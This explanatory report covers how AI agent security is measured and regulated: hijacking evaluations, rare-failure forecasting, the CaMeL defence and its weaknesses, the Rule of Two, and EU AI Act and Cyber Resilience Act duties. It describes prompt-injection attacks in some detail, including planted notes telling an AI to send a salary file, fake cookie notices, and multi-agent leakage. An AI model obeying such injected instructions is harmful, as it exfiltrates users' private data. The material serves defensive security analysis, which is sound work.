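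The same difficulty affects the 0% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6 on coding tasks. This zero is stronger evidence than one from a static test, because Gray Swan's tool had 200 attempts at each goal and revised its attacks as it went. The strength of the evidence depends partly on the number of goals. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on coding, 70% and 25%, would fit a test with as few as 20 goals, in which case up to 15% of goals could be achievable by the rule of three. The quality of the attacker matters even more. Gray Swan's stronger attacker for the graphical interface achieved twelve times as many goals as the earlier one, and a stronger attacker might achieve some of the coding goals too.

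*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared known attacks with new ones developed for a single model. CAISI staff tested an agent running on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the test's simulated office tasks, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

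The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments they weren't designed for, so a real attacker may not need to know exactly what the victim's agent is doing. CAISI found that success varied widely between five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. CAISI recommended looking at each task separately, because an average can hide a high success rate on the task that would do the most damage.

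### Forecasting failures too rare to show up in a test

A test with no successful attacks is more informative if the testers also measure how close each input came to causing a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by collecting many answers, or they can calculate the model's probability of giving one particular harmful answer without waiting for that answer to appear.

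The method forecasts how bad the worst query will be when the model receives far more queries than the testers tried. It uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. First, the testers convert each query's elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a nearly straight line at the top end. The testers fit that line to their ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they find the score that only one query in *n* should exceed:

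ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here *a* and *b* describe the fitted line. The score is then converted back into a probability. Along the line, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves.

| Number of queries | Worst query's chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
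| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. The rule of three would then put the average failure rate below 0.3%. That bound is correct, but the tester couldn't tell from it that a larger set would include a query with a one in ten chance of a harmful answer. The forecast predicts this from the trend among the most dangerous queries.

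Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250.

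A forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it gives developers false confidence. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the simpler method's were too low 72% of the time. Because the line is fitted to only ten queries, a few unusual ones can change its slope, and the resulting error grows the further the forecast extends.

The calculation requires the test queries and the later ones to come from the same source. Some of the people asking can be malicious, but Jones and colleagues assume that they don't change their approach after seeing what fails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents an efficient way to estimate each query's risk and keeps the same assumption. If a share *F* of queries have a risk no higher than some limit, it puts the chance that at least one of *n* queries exceeds the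 limit at

1 − *F*ⁿ

This has the same form as the formula for repeated attempts, and it fails for the same reason when an attacker learns from each try.

If Irarrázaval had measured how close each of the 6,000 emails came to working, this kind of forecast could have estimated the risk from 600,000 more emails by similar people. It couldn't have covered a professional who studied Fiu for a month, because the existing emails don't indicate how dangerous that person's emails would be. A developer can partly address this by using an automated attacker as the source of queries and forecasting what it would achieve with a hundred times as many tries, though the forecast wouldn't apply to a better attacker.

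## CaMeL: limiting the harm a deceived model can do

No security test can rule out an attacker who is better than the testers. Some developers therefore assume that attackers will sometimes deceive the model, and they restrict what it can do when that happens. In Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich says that models have become better at distinguishing instructions from data but are still "very, very far from being reliable."

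In March 2025, Tramèr and researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a way of building agents that doesn't depend on the model resisting deception. Ordinary software outside the model decides which actions to allow. A cleverly written email may persuade a language model, but its wording doesn't affect a program that only checks where an address came from. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) names four other systems that work on the same principle.

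### One request, step by step

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) reproduces an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

An ordinary agent would read the notes before deciding what to do next, so a sentence in them could give it a new task. In CaMeL, a planning model first writes the whole plan as a short program. Its input is the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the notes.

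| Step | Action | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the notes of the last meeting | The notes |
| 2 | Extract Bob's address | The notes |
| 3 | Extract the document's name | The notes |
| 4 | Fetch the document with that name | The user's files, but the notes determined which one |
| 5 | Send the document to the address | |

A second model, the quarantined model, does the extraction in steps 2 and 3. It reads the notes but has no tools, so it can only return a value, such as an email address.

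An ordinary program, called an interpreter, runs the plan. It attaches a record to every value, listing the value's sources and who may read it. These records carry over to anything computed from the value. The notes are untrusted, so the address from step 2 is untrusted too.

Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a fixed rule for that tool. The rule for email might allow a message if the user typed the recipient's address, or if the recipient already has permission to read everything in the message. Otherwise the interpreter blocks the message or prompts the user for approval.

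Suppose an attacker who can edit the notes adds a line telling any AI to send the salary file to his address. The quarantined model may obey and return his address in step 2 and the name of the salary file in step 3. At step 5, the interpreter finds that the address came from the notes and that the address's owner has no permission to read the file, so it doesn't send the email, even though the model was completely deceived.

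Willison had proposed splitting the work between two models in 2023. His design would have kept the attacker from adding a step, but it would still have sent the attacker the file because it didn't track where the address came from.

The same rule can block a legitimate request. If Bob doesn't yet have permission to read the document, the interpreter can't distinguish his real address in the notes from an attacker's.

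### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee in two parts. The agent takes only actions in a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information, and the rules apply to every action. Outside text can influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a branch. If the interpreter works correctly, no number of attempts lets an attacker change the plan or get the agent to take an action that the rules forbid.

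Even with this guarantee, the agent's answers can be false. If someone changes the date of a meeting in the notes, the agent will report the wrong date. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a document containing an instruction, disguised as a system message, to forward the file to an outside address. The agent might repeat the instruction in its summary, and the user might follow it. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so any attacker's text that the user pastes into it reaches the planning model.

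An attacker can also misuse an action that the user wanted. In the example, the attacker could change the document's name in the notes so that Bob receives a different document that Bob has permission to read. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* that one of the two successful attacks in the CaMeL researchers' own tests was of this kind. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document, and the attacker had changed the document. The CaMeL researchers had excluded such cases from their threat model. The benchmark counted the other attack as successful only because the agent had quoted a hotel review word for word.

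The interpreter can have bugs too. Garby and colleagues found that when a plan inserted an untrusted value into longer text, the interpreter could treat the value as trusted. It also marked a variable as secret when a step that depended on secret data changed it, but not when that step left it unchanged. An unchanged variable can also reveal secret data. For example, if a variable changes only when an account balance is below some limit, leaving it unchanged reveals that the balance is not below the limit. They built their own system with a computer-checked proof that rules out this class of error.

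### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o with their own run of the unprotected model.

| | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
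|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o with CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

When nobody was attacking, the agent with CaMeL completed about 29 fewer tasks in every hundred than the unprotected agent. Under attack, the two completed about the same number, because the attacks often kept the unprotected agent from finishing its tasks. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than simple filters.

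Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how often attacks occur and how much they cost. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack. Over 1,000 tasks, CaMeL would leave a person with about 294 more tasks to do and would prevent an average of 0.58 successful attacks. It would save money if a successful attack cost more than about 510 times as much as doing a task by hand. At $5 a task, that is about $2,500. An agent with access to a company's bank account could easily lose that much, but one that summarises public news probably couldn't.

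Other researchers who ran CaMeL got lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 using Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 others the plan didn't do what the user had asked, and in most of the remaining 26 the rules blocked the plan. A better planning model could fix the first kind of failure, but the rules would still block the same legitimate actions.

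Garby and colleagues measured the effect of the rules separately by running CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without them. They used two newer models and ran each of 16 tasks three times.

| | GPT-5.2, tasks completed | MiMo-v2.5, tasks completed | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| Rules on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |

Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model stopped over 99% of these attacks. The rules stopped the rest, but they also reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The benchmark understates the value of the rules because, in about two-thirds of its combinations of task and attack, the attacker wanted something that no sensible plan for the task would include, such as a payment when the user had asked for a summary. An attacker who knew that the plan included a payment would try to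 change the recipient, and without the rules nothing outside the model would stop him.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a much simpler defence on AgentDojo, in which a language model deletes suspicious instructions from everything the agent reads. As with CaMeL, no attacks succeeded when they used GPT-4o, and the agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks, about 20 percentage points more than with CaMeL. But this result depends on the filter recognising each attack, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the benchmark's attacks weak. CaMeL's result follows mostly from its design, so it is better evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

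Some newer designs reduce task completion less. *Kairos* (2026) reports that its system completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks with one model, compared with 87.0% without protection. On open-ended tasks, where the agent often has to read something before it can choose its next step, the system completed 37.1% under attack and the unprotected agent 55.5%. *AgentDyn* (2026) likewise found that every defence it tested on GPT-4o lost much of its usefulness on such tasks.

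### Faulty rules and tired users

A rule covers only the cases its author thought of. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a check on outgoing messages that looked for the recipient in fields with names such as "recipient", "to" and "email". The benchmark's email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check missed them. Like the missing condition in the invoice page, this kind of mistake doesn't show up in honest use. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules.

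Some rules also have to cover more than one action. A company might want its agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, but CaMeL applies its rules to each action as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole plan before it runs. It caught all seven of their deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose the plans to illustrate what CaMeL's rules can't easily express, so the result doesn't measure how often such problems occur.

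Restrictions can also spread through a system, because anything computed from restricted data becomes restricted too. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their simulations, better system design reduced the loss of usefulness but couldn't eliminate it, so developers also need a safe way to lift restrictions.

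The obvious way is to ask the user, but Anthropic's study of Claude Code showed that people tire of approving requests. If users were as careless about emails as the testers who had seen 50 or more requests, an attacker whose message needed approval would succeed about 95% of the time, even though the interpreter had correctly flagged the address. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the approval screen may lack the information a person needs to judge the action.

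Tallam and Miller suggest dividing actions by risk. The agent could read a calendar without approval, but would need a quick confirmation to move a file and stronger approval to send money. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, which gives the planning model information about the rules so that it can choose a plan that needs fewer approvals. Prudentia completed more tasks and needed less human approval than earlier systems that enforced the same rules.

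### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers have to build CaMeL into an agent, but users can follow simpler rules. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advises them never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make such an agent find the private data and send it to the attacker. Even loading an image can count as communication, because the image's web address can contain stolen data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, however easily the model is deceived.

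Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is similar but also covers damage other than theft. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An email assistant normally has all three. It could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, by working without access to private data, or by sending messages only when the recipient is trusted or the user has approved the draft. A sales department couldn't use the first version, since its most valuable emails may come from strangers. Meta accepts that some useful agents won't fit the rule, and that users may approve actions without looking. Like CaMeL, the rule doesn't prevent false information in the agent's answer.

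Both simple rules apply to a whole session, while CaMeL tracks individual values. Under the Rule of Two, an assistant that has read a stranger's email and can see private files needs supervision for every message to a new recipient. CaMeL could let it send a message without supervision if the user dictated the text and typed the address. That flexibility is the main reason to accept CaMeL's extra complexity.

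Software can also enforce a simple rule, such as blocking outgoing email once both untrusted and sensitive material have reached the agent. When *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested this rule, the attack failed in all five trials, whereas it succeeded in all five when the agent had only a written instruction not to leak data. The agent completed its ordinary task every time. Five trials would be very weak evidence of a model's resistance to persuasion, but they are stronger evidence about a fixed rule, because the rule doesn't vary with the attacker's wording.

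Some deployed agents rely on a sandbox, which limits the files and programs the agent can reach. The security company Sophos reports that OpenClaw, the program behind the email assistant Fiu, has an optional sandbox, and that its documentation warns this is "not a perfect security boundary". A sandbox can keep a deceived agent away from other files on the computer, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing an email account it is allowed to use.

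### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants in a Slack message. One agent read the database, a second summarised the result, and a third sent the message. Each ran CaMeL with no extra rules about data. An attacker had put an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

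The first two agents treated this text as data, but the second included its summary in its request to the third. The third agent's planning model read that request as if it came from the user and added a step to the plan that emailed the details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. The fix lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Having to plan in advance seems to hinder stronger models less, though rules about data would lower completion rates further.

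Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before deciding where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches in advance for whatever might appear. The plans averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading unprotected agents.

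More branches in a plan give an attacker more options. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, so that the agent would click on it and land on the attacker's website. The click was part of the plan, so the attack didn't break the guarantee. A rule against such clicks would be hard to write, because a click can close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

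### How the rules change the threshold

Fixed rules let a company set separate standards for the model's mistakes and for the harm an attacker can do. Suppose the company that uses a model to read its invoices has payment software that pays only suppliers on file, and never more than the amount on the purchase order. The dishonest supplier can still make the model read 1,000 as 10,000 every time, an attack success rate of 100%. But the purchase order is for 1,000, so the software sends the invoice to a clerk instead of paying it, and the attack takes no money from the company.

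The model's failure rate now mostly determines how much work the system saves. If the model misreads 1% of a thousand invoices, the clerk has at most about ten extra invoices to check, and the company will probably be satisfied. If it misreads 30%, the company may prefer to use typists. In either case, the supplier can take no more than the purchase orders allow.

The company still has to decide how much loss the rules should allow. If it lets invoices exceed the order by 5% to cover delivery charges, the supplier can take an extra $50 on every $1,000 order. A more accurate model might make this harder, but the company should allow the 5% only if it could afford to lose that much on every order.

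## Safety standards and EU law: separate rules for faults and attacks

A company can decide how much it is prepared to lose on an invoice, but regulators and standards bodies set the limits for products that can kill people, such as brakes. They usually set a maximum probability for random faults, and they treat attacks quite differently.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

European and American guidance for large aircraft says that any failure likely to cause a crash with many deaths should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The European guidance explains where this number came from. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The guidance assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the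 risk among them:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

Nobody could confirm this figure by testing, because by the rule of three it would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts, which they know from tests and years of service. If two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, either can take over from the other, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

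Cars have a similar rule in the standard ISO 26262, which sorts hazards into four classes by how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could still avoid harm. For the strictest class, the target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. In a fleet of a million cars that each spend 300 hours a year on the road, this target allows about three such failures a year.

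These limits don't cover software bugs. A bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, so it doesn't have a failure rate the way a worn-out part does. The standards instead require more thorough design, review and testing for more dangerous functions. Regulators had therefore abandoned probabilities for software even where nobody was attacking it.

### Rating how hard an attack is

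Under the standard ISO/SAE 21434, manufacturers rate how feasible each attack on a car is. One of its methods gives points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the vehicle, access to it and equipment that an attacker needs, with more points for a harder attack.

Suppose someone spends several months working out how to start a car by connecting a device to its wiring, and then sells copies of the device to thieves. The table scores both stages with the example points in the standard's annex.

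| | Inventing the attack | Using a finished device |
|---|---|---|
| Time | up to six months: 17 | up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | none: 0 |
| Knowledge of the car | restricted: 3 | public: 0 |
| Access | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | specialised: 4 | specialised: 4 |
| Total | 34 | 8 |
| Feasibility | very low | high |

The car is the same in both columns, but its rating changed because the device went on sale. A manufacturer therefore has to redo the rating whenever attackers learn something new.

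AI may require many such revisions. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that AI reduces the expertise, time and resources an attacker needs, and the standard awards points for all three. If AI cut the inventor's work to a week (1 point) and let someone merely proficient do it (3 points), the total would drop from 34 to 15, and the rating would rise from very low to medium.

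The probability of an attack would be hard to calculate, and people could easily misuse it. A part's failure rate changes slowly enough for engineers to measure, but the rate of attacks on a car model may be zero for five years and then jump when someone posts instructions online.

Attacks also violate the assumption that components fail independently, which failure probabilities like 10⁻⁹ depend on. A malicious message that compromises the main computer will also compromise a backup running the same software. Random faults might disable three cars in a million each year, but an attacker who found a flaw in the cars' internet connection could try to exploit it on all of them in one afternoon.

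Feasibility ratings also have drawbacks. Two experts can rate the same attack differently, and a rating of "low" can't be used to calculate how many people are likely to be hurt across a fleet of cars. Regulators have accepted this imprecision. UN Regulation 155, which covers the cybersecurity of new cars in the EU, requires manufacturers to assess and manage the risk of attack but sets no maximum probability. European aircraft rules similarly require protection against deliberate electronic interference but set no numerical limit comparable to 10⁻⁹.

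### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also separates faults from attacks. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. In the European Commission's online text of Article 15, paragraph 4 deals with faults and paragraph 5 with attacks.

Under paragraph 4, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. For example, a mammography reader might recall too many women after a scanner upgrade. Backups and fail-safe plans are listed as possible safeguards. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect the system's later behavior.

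Paragraph 5 requires a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the developer must prevent, detect and respond to several types of attack, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to make the model err. The mention of deceptive inputs suggests that the law is meant to cover a dermatologist who alters images before sending them to an insurer. But the dermatologist is entitled to send images, so a lawyer could dispute whether they are an unauthorised third party, a term that fits an outside hacker better.

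Neither paragraph sets a numerical threshold. Paragraph 3 requires developers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and Article 13 requires them to include the level of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested. But the Act doesn't say what unit to use for resistance to attack or how many attempts the tester should make, so one developer could report successes per attempt and another successes per target after 100 attempts. Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but doesn't mention cybersecurity by name.

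European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the detail, and they too are handling faults and attacks separately. The draft standard prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness, including how to choose performance measures and test them. Another draft, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity, including how to identify threats specific to AI and select defences. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), standards create a presumption of conformity once the EU has published them in its Official Journal, which means authorities will presume that a developer who follows a standard meets the corresponding legal duty. An attack limit in the cybersecurity standard would therefore carry nearly the force of law, but a single limit would hardly suit both exam-marking software and a medical device.

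The standards are late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives this as one of the main reasons for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, including those in Article 15.

| | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Standalone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
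| Cars, aircraft and, since the 2026 changes, machinery | Not directly; the rules for each sector are to include similar requirements |

A developer that has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This exemption is fairly reasonable for random faults, because an unchanged system in unchanged conditions should fail about as often as before. But attackers will keep improving, so a system that was hard to attack in November 2027 could be easy to attack two years later and still be exempt.

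Article 15 also doesn't cover several of the systems discussed in earlier sections. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes software that only confirms a person's identity, such as face unlocking, and normally doesn't include email assistants or coding agents. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must, however, test them against attack. That duty has no numerical limit, but the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

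### "Known exploitable vulnerabilities"

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and hardware sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, except vehicles and some other products with their own rules. From 11 December 2027, the *Annexes to the Cyber Resilience Act* require manufacturers to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where applicable and on the basis of a risk assessment. Many AI developers will have to meet this requirement, and Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that a high-risk AI system that satisfies the Act's security requirements also satisfies the matching parts of Article 15.

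In effect, the rule sets a limit of zero for one category of flaws, so its reach depends on which flaws belong to that category. Under the Act, a vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it "under practical operational conditions". The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, from March 2026, excludes flaws that can be used only in a laboratory or simulation.

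The Act doesn't define "known". According to the draft guidance, an exploitable flaw counts as known to the manufacturer if a prominent public database lists it or reliable media have reported it widely. It can also count as known if a researcher privately warns the manufacturer or the manufacturer finds it in its own tests. Because such reports are sometimes wrong, the manufacturer may take a limited time to check whether the flaw is real and affects its product.

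On its own, this definition would give manufacturers a reason not to look for flaws. A company that scans its software with AI and finds 200 flaws has to deal with them before the product goes on sale, while a less careful competitor may know of none. Hans de Vries of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, said in May 2026 that companies no longer have any reason to plead ignorance, because AI tools can show them their flaws. He expected companies that miss such flaws to face lawsuits, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software* (2026) reports. The draft guidance doesn't go that far, since it counts only flaws the manufacturer has learned of, not those a scan would have revealed. But the Act separately requires regular security testing, which makes it risky to avoid looking for flaws.

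For products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, EU law can make a manufacturer liable for harm from a flaw that it could have fixed with a security update but didn't, according to *Product Risks Today* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields.

The rule works best for flaws that a programmer can remove, such as the missing condition in the invoice page. It is harder to apply to prompt injection. Every developer knows that attackers can sometimes hijack an AI agent through an email under practical conditions, so a literal reading of the rule could keep every such agent off the market, including one that resists 97.6% of attacks. The phrase about risk assessment probably prevents this result, but then someone has to decide what remaining attack success rate is acceptable, and the rule contains no guidance on that.

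### When reports arrive faster than repairs

An unnamed organisation told ENISA (2026) that it recorded about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026. When it began using the newest AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day. Even if many of these were minor, no company could examine and repair that many vulnerabilities each day, and test the fixes, with the staff it needed for 500 a quarter.

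Outside reports have caused similar trouble. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their vulnerability disclosure programme in January 2026 because they couldn't keep up with the volume of reports, many of them poor. ENISA says the quality of AI-written reports has since improved considerably. This helps maintainers, but it also means they can no longer dismiss most of the reports.

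The Commission published its final guidance on the Act in July 2026. Freshfields explains that manufacturers don't have to fix every known vulnerability as soon as they discover it. If they find one shortly before a product's release, they can weigh its severity, how easily someone could exploit it and the harm it could do against a good reason for waiting, such as a slightly later release that might fix several other flaws too. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's willingness to take risks are not sufficient reasons to leave a flaw in place. The guidance isn't binding, but the Cybersecurity Coalition expects it to influence how national authorities enforce the law (*European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, 2026).

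Fixing everything at once could also do harm. ENISA points out that hasty updates can break working systems, and that attackers can compare a program before and after a repair to find the flaw in copies that users haven't updated.

ENISA recommends tools such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) for deciding which flaws to fix first. EPSS estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days, which is close to the probability of attack that car and aircraft regulators avoid using. It is useful because it ranks a very large number of flaws using data on past exploitation. If a manufacturer has 50 flaws that each have a 20% chance of exploitation and 950 that each have a 0.1% chance, it should expect attackers to exploit about 10 of the first group and one of the second. Fixing the first group, which is 5% of the flaws, would therefore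 remove about 91% of the expected exploitation.

Real attacks seem to concentrate on a small share of flaws. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, says the number of vulnerabilities that attackers have used or are likely to use has stayed largely flat while the total has risen sharply. The Next Web (2026) reported that the security company VulnCheck found 495 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 and called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

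However, EPSS scores only published vulnerabilities, so it can't rank those a manufacturer has just found with its own AI scan. It also scores flaws one at a time, but ENISA warns that attackers can combine several low-risk ones into a serious attack. A company that always postponed fixing low-scoring flaws could leave such a combination open for years.

### Should the law set a maximum attack success rate?

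A legal limit would make products easier to compare, because a regulator could require every developer to use the same test, with the same number of attempts and the same definition of success. At present, a buyer can't rank GPT-6 Sol against Claude Fable 5.2 from their published rates.

A numerical limit would also make companies easier to hold to account. After an attack, a developer can nearly always argue that its security was "appropriate to the relevant circumstances", as Article 15 requires, and an authority would need experts to show otherwise. If the law allowed no more than 5% of a named set of attacks to succeed within 20 tries, a laboratory could test whether a system met the limit, and a small company would know when it had done enough. The limits for fake faces and fingerprints show that such a rule can work, at least for attacks that testers can describe in advance.

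The main argument against a legal limit on attack success rates is that the rate depends on the attacker as much as on the product. Under a limit of 10%, Claude Opus 4.6 would have passed on the graphical interface against Gray Swan's earlier attacker (7.1%) and failed against the stronger one (85.7%).

If the regulator specified the attacker, developers would prepare for that attacker. This is less of a problem for hardware, because if a manufacturer improves a part until it passes an endurance test, the part lasts longer. A model trained to resist a published list of attacks may be no safer against others, as adaptive attackers showed with MetaSecAlign. The regulator could keep the test attacks secret and replace them every year, but results from different years would no longer be comparable.

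A limit can also become a target, because a developer who gets legal protection at 5% has little legal reason to reach 1%. The law also changes more slowly than attacks do. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first high-risk systems will have to meet Article 15 forty months later. An attack list written at the start of that period would have missed most of the attacks on AI agents described in earlier sections.

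These objections are strong against one permanent limit for all AI systems, but much weaker against a minimum standard for particular attacks that change slowly, such as holding a printed photo up to a phone. For language models, requiring developers to publish test results would probably do more good than setting a limit. If the cybersecurity standard required them to state what the attacker knew, the number of attempts, the unit and the date of the test, buyers could compare products and decide how much risk to accept. Developers could still train for the test, so outside laboratories would need the right to try their own attacks and publish the results.

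Regulators may eventually have better data for setting limits. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in products already on sale. According to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, they must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation and add details within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Aviation's 10⁻⁹ limit began with a record of accidents, and these reports could become a similar record of attacks. They won't yield an attack success rate, though, because manufacturers don't have to report failed attempts.

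## Calculating an acceptance threshold

EU law leaves the acceptable attack success rate open, so a company that deploys an AI system has to work one out for itself. The easier case is the one in which nobody is attacking. Let *f* be the failure rate, *L* the average loss from an error, and *B* the benefit each time the company uses the system. Using it makes sense if

*f* × *L* < *B*

Suppose the invoice software saves $1 of a typist's time per invoice, and each misreading costs $5 to correct. Over 100 invoices, the company saves $100, and correcting 20 errors would cost the same amount, so it can accept a failure rate of up to 20%. If the typists also misread 2% of invoices, the limit rises to 22%, because the company was already paying to correct those errors.

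If a system makes two kinds of error, each kind needs its own loss. In the British mammography study, the AI would have raised about five extra false alarms for each extra cancer it caught. On those figures, the AI beats the human reader if missing a cancer does more than five times as much harm as a false alarm.

### When attacks pay

Someone who attacks for money does a similar calculation. Cormac Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that such an attacker's average gain has to exceed the average cost, counting the attacks that fail. The cost includes finding victims and turning stolen access into money. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *G* when it succeeds, the attacker makes a profit when

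*p* × *G* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*G*

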